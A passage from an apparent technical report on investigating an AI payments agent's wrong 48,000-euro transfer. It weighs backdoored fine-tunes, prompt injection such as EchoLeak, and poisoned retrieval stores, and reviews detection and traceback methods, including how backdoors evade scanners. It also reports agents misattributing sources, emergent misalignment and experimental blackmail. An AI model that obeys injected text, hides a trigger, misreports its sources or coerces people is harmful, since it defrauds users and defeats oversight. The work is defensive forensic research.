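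If the context is lost, the investigator can compare the models themselves, which is called model diffing. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested methods that compare two models' weights, internal activations or output probabilities and turn the difference into a ranked list of words. If someone secretly trained a model to talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

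Their best method takes the difference between the two sets of weights at each layer and extracts the main directions in which the fine-tune changed the model. It then translates each direction $x$ into words with

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,x)\big)$$

Here $J_\ell$ is a matrix that estimates how the layers after layer $\ell$ would change that direction, on average over ordinary text. $W_U$ is the model's output matrix, which turns the result into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The researchers planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters and made 12 test cases from them, including six in which they had trained the model to leave no trace on ordinary text. In 11 of the 12 cases, a word that named the hidden behaviour was among the ten highest-scoring words.

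An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Training the fine-tune to match its parent on clean inputs hid the backdoors from methods that compare activations or outputs, but not from those that compare weights. Rearranging the model's hidden units had the opposite effect, and no single method resisted both. The researchers also knew which words to look for in the lists, which an investigator would not.

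False positives are a problem too. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger just as highly in a control as in the backdoored model, because both had learned to recognize it. A model trained on invoices would presumably react strongly to banking terms whether or not anyone had tampered with it. The best comparison is therefore a second fine-tune of the same parent model, trained for the same job on data the investigator trusts.

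Tanveer also found that comparing weights can reveal an edit but can't always show whether it is harmful. In the edited Phi-2 file, the largest change to a row of weights was 226 standard deviations above the average, even though the model behaved almost exactly like the original on ordinary prompts. But a harmless fine-tune also produced anomalies in the weights. None of the planted outputs survived when he rounded the weights to 4-bit precision, a common way of compressing models, so an investigator who tests a compressed copy instead of the exact file in use could wrongly clear the model.

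### Searching the saved checkpoints

If the fine-tune misbehaves and the parent doesn't, copies saved during training (checkpoints) can show when the behaviour appeared. The investigator tests a copy from the middle of the run, then one from the middle of the first half if that copy misbehaves or the second half if it doesn't, and so on. With 64 copies, six tests are enough to find the last good copy and the first bad one. The examples the model saw between those two are the most likely cause, and the investigator can focus the training-data attribution methods on them.

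This shortcut can fail if the behaviour fades after it appears. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened one of their backdoors. Chance can also mislead the search, because a bad copy may behave correctly in every test. A copy that misdirects half of its payments will make ten correct ones in a row only about once in a thousand tries, but a copy that misdirects one in ten will do so about 35% of the time. The investigator has to run enough tests to be likely to catch the rarer behaviour.

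Early copies may not yet be able to use the payment tool, so the first copy to send money to the wrong account might only be the first that could send money at all. The test should therefore also require each copy to complete a payment to the right account.

If every copy saved during training behaves well but the delivered file misbehaves, somebody probably changed the model after training, as Tanveer did with Phi-2. If even the earliest copy misbehaves, the fault may have come from the parent model, or the email may fool even an ordinary model.

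### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that looks for unknown triggers in a model's files. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models tend to reproduce examples they memorised during poisoning, often with the trigger included.
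2. Find the strings of text that recur across these outputs.
3. Put pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts, and score each piece by how much the model reacts as if it were a trigger.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them sharply changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step is

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\mathrm{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\mathrm{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\mathrm{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

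where $x$ is the candidate, $P$ is a set of ordinary prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of each term. The attention term $L_{\mathrm{attn}}$ is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $L_{\mathrm{ent}}$ is low when the output becomes very predictable, and $L_{\mathrm{div}}$ is low when the model's usual answer becomes improbable. A real trigger should score low on all of them.

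The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These are good results, but all 41 models had the same trigger and reply, so they show how well the scanner works across different models and training methods, and provide little evidence about different backdoors. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, since a scanner with a true rate as high as 20% could still raise none. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the search selected fragments of the planted reply instead of the trigger.

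The scanner found working triggers in five of six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code. Its last step needs a test of what counts as a sharp change, and for these models the researchers used a program that detects vulnerable code. To scan the payments model, they would need a test for altered bank details. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the method works best on fixed replies, may miss other types of backdoor and can't scan models available only through an online service.

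Triggers that consist of a topic or tone are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This casts doubt on the assumption that such a trigger will appear in the leaked text, although the test wasn't a full run of Microsoft's scanner, which varies its sampling settings.

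Other scanners have different weaknesses. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for reading triggers from the weights without running the model. It recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but after training designed to evade the method, the trigger no longer ranked first. BAIT, an older scanner, tries to recover the planted reply instead of the trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a test of BAIT that included three closed OpenAI models, so it would suit a company without access to the weights. But BAIT assumes a fixed reply. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on three families of their own models, it detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoors.

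Tanveer's scanner labelled four of five backdoored files "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean files. It never labelled a file "clean", so its results could support an accusation but could not clear anybody. Tanveer had also used files from the development set to refine the rule for combining the evidence, so results on unfamiliar files could be worse.

An incident investigator already knows the harmful action and could try to work backwards from it to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this with triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes further training that gets a poisoned model to output its own trigger. An investigator should do this only on a copy of the model, because the training changes the evidence.

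The recorded context of the incident may be more useful than any of these methods. If a backdoor caused the payment, the trigger was almost certainly somewhere in that context, and the investigator can remove or reword one passage at a time until the payment goes to the right account. The result still needs careful interpretation, because many strings can set off the same backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a fragment of the trigger often worked, and one of the working triggers their scanner produced looked nothing like the planted one. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), quite different words also produced the harmful responses. A string that reliably switches the behaviour on is strong evidence of a hidden condition in the model. To connect that condition with the lost 48,000 euros, the investigator has to find the string, or something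 that works the same way, in what the agent read that morning.

### Probing the internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally and estimates whether the model is about to misbehave. Matsuoka reports that probes tested on sleeper agents built for research scored above 99% on a measure of how often a classifier ranks a bad case above a normal one. Some of these probes were built from generic pairs of contrasting examples that gave no hint of the trigger. An investigator could run such a probe on the recorded context and see whether its score rises when the agent reads the email.

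A probe requires some idea of what the misbehaviour is, as Petrowitsch and colleagues point out, and an attacker may be able to train a backdoor to avoid a known probe. A strong response may also be ambiguous, because a probe that detects when the model is about to do something harmful might respond in the same way when a clean model obeys an injected instruction. Running the probe on the parent model, with emails known to contain injections, would show how well it distinguishes the two cases. If the probe doesn't respond, that counts against a backdoor only if it has already worked on similar models with similar behaviour.

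### Undetectable backdoors in theory

Some backdoors may be impossible for any scanner to detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves two results about classifiers, which are models that assign labels to inputs.

An attacker can backdoor any classifier by adding a hidden check for a digital signature. The model then gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, a defender who can only query the model and doesn't have the secret key cannot feasibly find an input on which it differs from the clean model.

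The other result covers a defender who also has the weights and the training data. The attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting model from one trained without tampering. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and it applies only to simple networks built from random features. It doesn't cover present language models, which are transformers with many layers of learned weights. The query-only result is more relevant to them in principle, but someone with access to the weights might notice the part of the model that checks the signature.

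Both results concern a defender who has never seen a triggered input, but after an incident the company may have one. If it kept the exact context and can restore the agent's settings, it can replay the payment no matter how well the attacker hid the trigger. The results therefore give the company good reason to distrust a clean scan of a model before deployment, but much less reason to give up on an investigation after an incident.

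### Bad behaviour that nobody planted

A fine-tune can also make a model harmful by accident. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, and sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when they changed the training requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class.

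If the contractor had trained the model on carelessly chosen examples of sharp practice, the model could have become untrustworthy without anybody intending it. To the company this would look much like sabotage, because in both cases the fine-tune misbehaves while the parent model behaves well. The most useful test is to ask the fine-tune questions unrelated to invoices. Such emergent misalignment should show up in many of its answers, whereas an attacker who wants to avoid discovery has good reason to keep the rest of the model's behaviour normal.

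A trigger is not decisive evidence of a backdoored fine-tune. Betley and colleagues also made a version that was misaligned only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A model can also behave badly under certain conditions without a planted trigger. In Anthropic experiments described by Matsuoka, models sometimes resorted to blackmail when it seemed to be the only way to reach a goal.

The destination of the money may be more useful evidence. A model that had merely become hostile would be unlikely to invent a working account number. If the number appears nowhere in the context, it probably came from the training data, and the investigator should search the invoices for it. Even if it is there, it could be an old supplier's account that the model memorised. To prove sabotage, the investigator would need to trace both the account and the training examples to the same person.

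### The absence of confirmed public cases

In the sources he reviewed up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no publicly documented forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in a released model. This finding excludes models that researchers backdoored for experiments, some of which anyone can download.

Real cases are probably rare, because attackers have easier options and use them. One study that Matsuoka cites examined 98,380 public "skills" (add-ons for agents) and confirmed 157 as malicious. Ordinary code in an add-on or a model file will steal a password more reliably than a learned behaviour that depends on a trigger, the right tools and enough permissions.

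Poor detection could also explain the lack of reported cases. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and an injected prompt could also have left the tool trace that results. Scanners are new and still miss backdoors that researchers planted to test them. Confirming a backdoor also requires the parent model, the training records and the contractor's cooperation, and a company that has lost money may prefer to replace the model and say nothing.

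The strength of the evidence from the lack of confirmed cases depends on how likely a real case is to become public. If each case had a 5% chance of becoming public, ten cases would all stay hidden about 60% of the time, and a hundred less than 1% of the time. If the chance were 1%, a hundred cases would all stay hidden about 37% of the time. Nobody has measured this probability for learned backdoors, so the lack of confirmed cases is modest evidence that they aren't widespread and very little evidence about any one model. The company in the payments case could reasonably look for a hostile email first, but it should keep the exact model file and the recorded context in case it finds none.

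## The case for an injected prompt

Suppose the contractor's model was sound, and a supplier email in the payments case contained an instruction for whoever was handling the invoice to replace the bank details and pay at once. This technique is common. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that OWASP, a software security organisation, connects prompt injection with six of the ten categories in its list of agent risks. The article also cites researcher Simon Willison's warning that one injected prompt can turn an agent into a tool for stealing data if the agent can see private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. The payments agent meets all three conditions.

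If an injected prompt caused the harm, instruction-like text from an outsider was in the context before the first harmful tool call, and the harm stops when an investigator removes that text and reruns the agent. Timing alone can rule out an email. The agent changed the supplier's record before it paid, so an email it opened after that change can't have caused the change. The fault should also disappear in a new conversation without the email, unless the agent saved the text to its memory.

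### Why a model obeys an email

Developers can label which text came from the company and which from a supplier, but a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. The labels are also tokens, which the model has learned to take into account. Database software avoids a similar problem by passing a user's text separately from the command, so the text can't run as a command. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that natural language has no fixed format that would allow such strict checks.

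Training a model to ignore every instruction in an email would make it much less useful. *RAISED* (2026), which concerns defences for agents, gives the example of a message telling the user to enter a code sent to their inbox. Similarly, the payments agent should comply when an invoice asks the customer to quote a reference number. The model therefore has to judge whether an outsider's instruction fits the employee's request, and an attacker can write one that seems to fit. *ARGUS* (2026) uses the term "context-aware prompt injection" for text written for the agent's task and placed in material the agent needs for its decision.

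The injected text can be outside the body of an email. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes four flaws that could let instructions in through chat-channel details, log headers, link names and file paths. An investigator of the payments case should therefore examine the whole assembled context, including senders' display names and attachment names.

### Scoring each passage

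The context may contain hundreds of passages, and the hostile one may look ordinary. Context traceback ranks passages by how much they contributed to an output. Most methods start from the probability that the model assigns to that output, which *ContextCite* (2024) defines as the product of its tokens' probabilities.

Leave-one-out scoring removes one passage at a time and measures how far this probability falls:

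$$s_i = p(O \mid I, T) - p(O \mid I, T \setminus \{T_i\})$$

Here $O$ is the harmful output, $I$ is the instruction the model was given, $T$ is the full set of passages and $T_i$ is the passage under test. A high score means the output becomes much less likely without the passage. The score comes close to answering the but-for question, but it can be misleading when several passages would each produce the same output. The opposite test measures $p(O \mid I, T_i)$, the probability of the output when $T_i$ is the only passage the model is given. This test fails when the output depends on a combination of passages.

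Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide a joint payoff fairly, average a passage's effect over every possible selection of the others:

$$\phi(T_i)=\sum_{R\subseteq T\setminus\{T_i\}}\frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(R\cup\{T_i\})-v(R)\big]$$

$R$ is a selection of passages that leaves out $T_i$, $n$ is the total number of passages, and $v(R)$ is the probability of the harmful output when the model sees only $R$. The bracket is the change in that probability when $T_i$ is added to $R$. The fraction weights each selection by the chance that exactly those passages come before $T_i$ when all $n$ are put in random order.

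Suppose two emails name the same wrong account, and the probability of the wrong payment is 0.9 if the agent reads either or both of them and 0 if it reads neither. Leave-one-out gives each email a score of 0, and the Shapley value gives each 0.45. If the probability were 0.9 only when the agent read both emails, and 0 otherwise, each leave-one-out score would be 0.9, but the Shapley values would still be 0.45. Shapley values are therefore good for finding suspicious emails, but they don't show whether removing one would have prevented the payment.

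They also take a lot of computation. With 200 passages, the formula needs $2^{199}$ selections for each passage. In practice, researchers shuffle the passages, add them to the context one at a time and record how the probability changes, then average each passage's changes over many shuffles.

### ContextCite and TracLLM

ContextCite repeatedly leaves out a random set of passages and records the probability that the model would still produce the original output. It then fits a linear model that predicts this probability based on which passages were included, with most weights pushed to zero, and uses each passage's weight as its score. ContextCite can also trace a single statement instead of a whole response, which would suit an investigator who only wants to know where an account number came from.

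TracLLM saves work by testing passages in groups. As Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, describe it, the search for the $K$ most influential passages goes like this:

1. Halve the context repeatedly until there are more than $K$ groups.
2. Score each group, for example with Shapley values.
3. Keep the $K$ highest-scoring groups and discard the rest.
4. Halve the remaining groups and repeat until each contains a single passage.

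With 200 passages and $K = 5$, this takes about six rounds. A passage may matter only when a certain other passage is present, so averaging over every selection can hide its effect. TracLLM therefore averages only the largest increases, for example the top 20%. It also scores each passage with several methods and keeps the highest score.

### AttnTrace

A later paper from the same research group, *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), instead uses attention weights, which a model computes as it runs and which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The simplest way to use them is to average the weights from the output to all the tokens in a passage. This does worse than AttnTrace for two reasons, and AttnTrace has a remedy for each.

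First, attention within a passage tends to concentrate on a few tokens, often punctuation such as full stops, where the model may be gathering information about the whole sentence. The weights on the other tokens are mostly noise, so AttnTrace averages only the $K$ highest weights, where $K$ is normally five.

Second, a model's attention is limited, because the weights for each new token add up to one. If several passages call for the same output, they have to share it. When $m$ tokens attract equally strong attention, none of them can receive more than $1/m$ of the total. AttnTrace deals with this by subsampling: it scores the passages in many random selections from the context, where rival passages are less likely to appear together. The two steps are

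$$e_b(T_i)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j\in R_i}a_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b:\,T_i\in S_b}e_b(T_i)$$

where $a_j$ is the average attention that the output pays to token $j$, and $R_i$ is the set of the $K$ tokens in passage $T_i$ with the highest values. $S_b$ is one of $B$ random selections, and $\alpha_i$ is the final score. By default, AttnTrace uses 30 selections, each containing 40% of the passages.

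### How accurate the methods are

Wang, Geng and colleagues measured precision, the share of flagged passages that were malicious, and recall, the share of malicious passages that the method flagged. Their best-known comparison uses HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require information from several documents. AttnTrace scored 0.95 on both measures and took about 8 seconds per case, compared with 0.80 and about 135 seconds for TracLLM. The experiment planted false documents, although the paper's introduction describes them as malicious instructions.

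The results for injected instructions come from other datasets. The following test used MuSiQue, a question-answering dataset. The researchers picked five random places in each context of about 11,000 words and inserted an instruction to give a wrong answer.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
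| Shapley values, estimated by sampling | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 |
| RAGOrigin | 0.99 | 0.81 | 9 |

AttnTrace's accuracy lead over TracLLM is much smaller here. Testing each passage alone did as well as TracLLM in a hundredth of the time. It did well because each copy of the instruction worked without the others. The repetition also explains why leave-one-out did so badly. Leave-one-out might do much better on a single hostile email.

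RAGOrigin, published in 2026 for systems that retrieve documents, matched AttnTrace on this test in less than half the time and did better on false documents. But it scores each passage independently. When the researchers split an instruction into four pieces and scattered them through the MuSiQue contexts, RAGOrigin's precision fell to 0.33, compared with 0.78 for AttnTrace. An investigator could run RAGOrigin first, then use AttnTrace if removing the passages RAGOrigin flags doesn't stop the harm.

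PromptLocate, another 2026 method, uses an injection detector to find the exact words of an injected instruction. It did poorly in the same researchers' tests on long contexts. On MuSiQue, about 1,093 of the 1,173 tokens it marked were clean. The researchers suspect that the detector had not been trained on long texts. PromptLocate also isn't designed to find false statements that contain no instruction.

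In tests of AttnTrace, six kinds of injection attack succeeded between 57% and 86% of the time. Removing the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest lowered the rate to at most 3%. The researchers also tried to write text that would produce the attacker's answer while attracting little attention from the model, but AttnTrace identified it every time.

The AttnTrace paper tested its method on a healthcare agent with three malicious entries in its memory. AttnTrace found at least 94% of them, and removing the passages it flagged cut the attack's success rate from 76–93% to 2–7%. Its precision was at most 0.60, the highest possible score, because it flagged five passages and only three were malicious.

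These methods rank passages, so one set to return five will return five even if nothing in the context is malicious. Most tests of these methods also involved tracing a short answer to a question, whereas an agent's harmful action may follow a long series of tool calls. In the payments case, tracing the transfer would probably lead to the supplier's record, which the agent had just altered, so the investigator should trace the earlier call that changed the bank details.

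### Tracing a closed model with an open one

AttnTrace needs attention weights, which providers of closed models don't disclose. If the payments agent had run on a closed model, the investigator could give an open model the recorded context and the harmful output, then measure which passages influence the open model most. Wang, Geng and colleagues used the small open model Llama-3.1-8B to trace outputs from several closed models this way. For GPT-5 on MuSiQue, they report a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.92, almost the same as when Llama produced the output itself. Removing the passages identified this way reduced the attack's success rate against GPT-5 from 60% to zero.

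Such a trace is indirect evidence, because it identifies text that would lead the open model towards the same output. It probably worked well here because the planted instruction stated the wrong answer outright, so almost any model would connect the two. It may work less well if the closed model's output depended on a subtle inference that the open model wouldn't make. It could also fail if the closed model had a backdoor, since the open model probably wouldn't react to the trigger. The investigator should treat the result as a lead, then remove the passage and run the closed model again.

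### Asking the model what it followed

Asking the agent which email made it change the bank details does not give a reliable answer. On the MuSiQue test, a small Llama model asked to cite the passages behind its answer had a precision of only 0.22 and a recall of 0.17. It did better with false documents, reaching 0.74 on both measures on one dataset. A stronger model might do better still, but the hostile text may still be influencing the model when it answers. In their TracLLM experiments, Wang and colleagues found that injected instructions could make a model cite the wrong passages.

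The agent may also credit the wrong source without being told to. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a system for checking agents' tool calls, warns its reviewing model that agents sometimes follow an instruction they have read but claim the user supplied the value. In the payments case, the agent might say the employee supplied the new account number. The investigator can check this claim against the recorded request.

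The reasoning an agent wrote before it acted is more useful. In experiments by Ahad and colleagues, agents usually cited the planted document in their reasoning, but the reasoning only identifies a passage to test.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of an injected prompt in a widely used product is EchoLeak, the flaw that Ezell and colleagues analysed in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated the attack. An outsider sent an email containing instructions. When an employee later asked Copilot a question about work, it retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the instructions, and put private information into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's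 browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker's server without anyone clicking on anything.

The email was worded as though it were meant for the employee and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's injection detector did not flag it. It also told its reader never to refer to the email, so Copilot's answer did not cite it as a source.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), published the details that June, after Microsoft had dealt with it. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and Reddy and Gujral also report no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw outside the research. EchoLeak showed that an email could make a commercial assistant leak private data, but it has no known victims. A lack of customer complaints would be weak evidence on its own, because a victim would have noticed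 at most what looked like a broken image.

An investigator looking for an attack like this would need several records:

| Record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | The email, its sender and when it arrived | Whether Copilot read it |
| Copilot audit log | That Copilot accessed the email while answering a particular question | What the question and answer said |
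| Stored prompts and responses | Private information inside an image address | Which passage caused it |
| Network log | A request that carried the information out | Why the answer contained that address |

According to Microsoft's documentation, the audit log lists the emails and files that Copilot accessed and marks any in which it detected an injection. EchoLeak evaded the detector, so its email would probably not have been marked. The log should still list that email, even though Copilot's answer doesn't mention it. An email from outside the company that Copilot accessed just before an unusual web request would be a strong lead.

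The audit log doesn't contain the full text of prompts and responses. Investigators have to get the text through separate tools, according to TechInformed's report on a guide that Microsoft published for them in June 2026. In its post introducing the guide, Microsoft (2026) recommends establishing who used the system and when, then what it accessed, and only then considering alerts about possible injections. This order makes sense because an alert means little until the investigator knows what the assistant did next.

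### Present but not the cause

An injected instruction may be in the context and have no effect. *ARGUS* counts an attack as successful only if it changes what the agent does next:

$$\pi(q,\tilde C_t)\not\equiv a_t$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, $\tilde C_t$ is the context with the injected text, $\pi$ is the agent's way of choosing an action, and $a_t$ is the action it would have taken without that text. The symbol $\not\equiv$ means the two actions differ in a way that matters for the task. An investigator can read the injected text in the log but has to estimate $a_t$ by rerunning the agent without that text.

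Models often ignore injected text. Even with three copies of the injected instruction in the context, GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer in 60% of the MuSiQue tests, and Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller model, did so in 38%. The harmful output can also appear without an attack. In the tests with false documents, some models gave the attacker's wrong answer up to 10% of the time with nothing planted.

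Detectors don't establish that an injection caused the harm, because many of them check only whether one is present. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor for agents, is designed to report any injected prompt it finds, even if the agent completed the user's task correctly. Detectors also raise false alarms. When Wang, Geng and colleagues ran a detector called DataSentinel on long contexts, it labelled every clean one malicious. When they gave it only the three passages that AttnTrace had ranked highest, the false-alarm rate fell to 6%, but the detector now missed up to 21% of the attacks. This combination suits an investigator better than either tool alone, because it first finds the text that influenced the output and then checks whether that text looks like an injection.

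Even that doesn't prove causation. For example, the newspaper Nikkei found that researchers from 14 universities hid instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to be positive. Wang, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini review a paper with this kind of instruction, and it strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace ranked the passage containing the instruction highest. But Wang, Geng and colleagues don't report a review of the same paper without the instruction, and the model might have recommended acceptance anyway.

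### The supplier's email

Suppose the investigator of the payments case finds an email in which one sentence is a request to update the bank details and pay the invoice that day. The investigator should delete only that sentence, since the rest of the email may contain the invoice. They should then connect the agent to a dummy bank and repeat the run many times.

If the agent pays the wrong account in 18 of 20 runs with the sentence and 2 of 20 without it, the estimated rates are $r_1 = 0.9$ and $r_0 = 0.1$. The share of the wrong payments that would not have happened without the sentence is then at least

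$$\frac{r_1-r_0}{r_1}=\frac{0.9-0.1}{0.9}\approx 89\%$$

as long as the replay matches the original conditions. Twenty runs leave a good deal of uncertainty in both rates. The investigator can also keep the sentence but change the account number. If the dummy payments go to the new number, the agent was taking it from the email.

These tests could show that the sentence caused the payment without showing that the agent obeyed it as an instruction. The agent might have believed that the supplier had changed banks, as a human clerk might. To find out, the investigator can replace the request with a plain statement that the account has changed. If the agent still updates the record and pays, a filter for hidden instructions would not have protected the company, and the company needs a way to confirm new bank details with the supplier.

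The wording also isn't enough to tell whether there was an attack. *Agent-Sentry* defines an injection as text addressed to the AI agent that isn't ordinary content for its source. The EchoLeak email would be easy to miss under that definition because it was written as if to a person. A genuine supplier might also ask for its bank details to be updated and for prompt payment.

Ordinary text can cause the same loss. If another supplier's email mentioned its own account number, and the agent confused the two companies, traceback might rank that email first. Deleting the number would then stop the wrong payment, even though there had been no attack. The investigator would have to find out who sent the email and who owns the account that received the 48,000 euros.

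## The case for corrupted retrieval or memory

Suppose the model was sound and the mailbox contained nothing hostile. Weeks before the payment, somebody had added a note to the supplier's record that the company had moved to a new bank, with a new account number. The agent fetched the record, changed the bank details to match the note and sent the money.

If a corrupted store caused the harm, the harm should recur in new conversations whenever a related task leads the agent to the same entry. It should continue if the company changes the model, because the new model reads the same entry. It should stop when the company restores a version of the store from before the corruption, which would not remove a backdoor in the model's weights.

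The payments log shows that the agent edited the bank details before it paid. A wrong number already in the field would explain the payment but not the edit. The investigator should therefore look for text that gave the agent a reason to make the change, such as a note in the record, another document or a saved memory. They also need the record as it stood before that morning, because the agent overwrote part of it.

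### False facts and stored instructions

A corrupted entry may contain a false statement that the model treats as true, such as "This supplier has moved to a new bank", or an instruction that it follows, such as "change the bank details and pay today". As with emails, a filter that looks for commands would miss the false statement.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches passages from a store and adds them to the model's context. In PoisonedRAG, one of the attacks they used, each planted text has one part that gets it retrieved and another that leads the model to the wrong answer. In the simplest version, the retrieval part is the victim's question, so an investigator should suspect a document that contains a question somebody later asked.

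The researchers also asked the model, GPT-4o-mini, which of the retrieved texts it had used. Its answers missed at most 1.6% of the planted instructions but between 17% and 33% of the false statements. Wang, Geng and colleagues had found the opposite pattern with a small Llama model and much longer contexts, so neither result can be assumed to hold generally.

The distinction between information and instructions is less clear in saved memories. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) give the example of a false memory that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. It is worded as a fact about the user, but an agent would treat it as a standing instruction.

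### RAGForensics

Zhang and colleagues designed RAGForensics to find the texts behind a wrong answer. It needs the user's question, the wrong answer and access to the store, but not the weights of the model or the retriever. It works as follows:

1. Use the system's own retriever to fetch the $K$ texts most relevant to the question. The default is five.
2. Show each text to a language model, along with the question and the wrong answer, and ask whether the text tries to induce that answer. The prompt tells this judge to ignore its own knowledge and whether the answer is correct.
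3. Remove every text that gets a "yes" and set aside those that get a "no".
4. Fetch the top $K$ again from what remains, and continue until $K$ texts have passed.

The aim is to choose a set of texts $D_p$ to remove from the store $D$ so as to minimise

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|}\mathbb{I}\big[\mathrm{LLM}(R(q_i,K,D\setminus D_p),\,q_i)\ \text{matches}\ t_i\big]$$

$Q$ is the set of questions that users complained about, $t_i$ is the wrong answer to question $q_i$, and $R$ returns the top $K$ texts. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the system gives the wrong answer and 0 if it doesn't. Deleting the whole store would probably stop the wrong answers too, so a good method must also keep the texts that didn't cause them.

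Across three attacks and three question sets, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. An adaptation of Poison Forensics, the method for tracing training data, missed 29% to 63% of the planted false statements. RAGForensics still performed well when the researchers added text designed to deceive the judge.

The false-alarm rate is less of a problem here than it was for training data. RAGForensics examines only the texts that the retriever returns, perhaps ten for one question, so a rate of 2.7% would usually mean no false alarms. However, the researchers planted five texts for every question, so their experiments don't measure how well the method would handle a single altered sentence in one of a company's records.

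Zhang and colleagues also propose a test for errors that no attack caused. The investigator removes the flagged texts and asks the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, they conclude that planted texts didn't cause it. This conclusion depends on the judge's accuracy, because the wrong answer would also come back if the judge had missed a planted text. The method can't trace attacks that aim to produce random errors instead of a chosen answer, because a random error gives too little information about which text to look for.

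### RAGOrigin and Needle-in-RAG

RAGOrigin, which did well against AttnTrace in tests on injected prompts, scores texts instead of asking for a verdict on each. Cui and Liu (2026) describe its method in *Needle-in-RAG*. It first decides how many texts to search by testing small batches, in order of similarity to the question, to see whether they reproduce the wrong output. It then scores each text on similarity to the question, relevance in meaning and influence on a stand-in model's output. Finally, a clustering algorithm uses the scores to separate poisoned texts from clean ones.

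Cui and Liu object that both methods identify only whole passages, and that several passages may support the same wrong answer without all being responsible for it. Deleting a whole passage can also be wasteful, because if one sentence in a supplier's record is false, the company will want to keep the rest.

Their own method, RAGCharacter, looks for the exact words. During normal operation it records the retrieved passages, the complete prompt, the output and the position of every passage in the prompt. After a complaint, it searches that record:

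1. Find the highest-ranked passage that contains the wrong answer, blank out only the matching words and run the model again. If the error disappears, stop.
2. Otherwise, blank out up to five passages, one at a time, and keep the one whose removal weakens the error most.
3. Do the same for up to five sentences in that passage, then for up to 12 shorter phrases.
4. Halve the best phrase up to six times, as long as the shorter piece still accounts for the error.

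If the error persists with those words blanked out, the search starts again, for up to three rounds. It reports the words that support the wrong answer separately from the shortest piece of text whose removal stops the error, because the two may differ. For example, blanking out half of an account number might stop a payment, but the investigator should quote the whole number in the report.

RAGCharacter's average score on four open models was between 0.77 and 0.98, depending on the attack and the question set, where 1 means an exact match with the planted words. The researchers also adapted RAGForensics and RAGOrigin to pick out phrases, and those versions scored between 0.28 and 0.82. They acknowledge that their own method may work better on attacks that state the wrong answer openly, because it uses that answer to decide where to look. That would suit the payments case, where the investigator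 can search for a distinctive account number.

### When the model gives no answer

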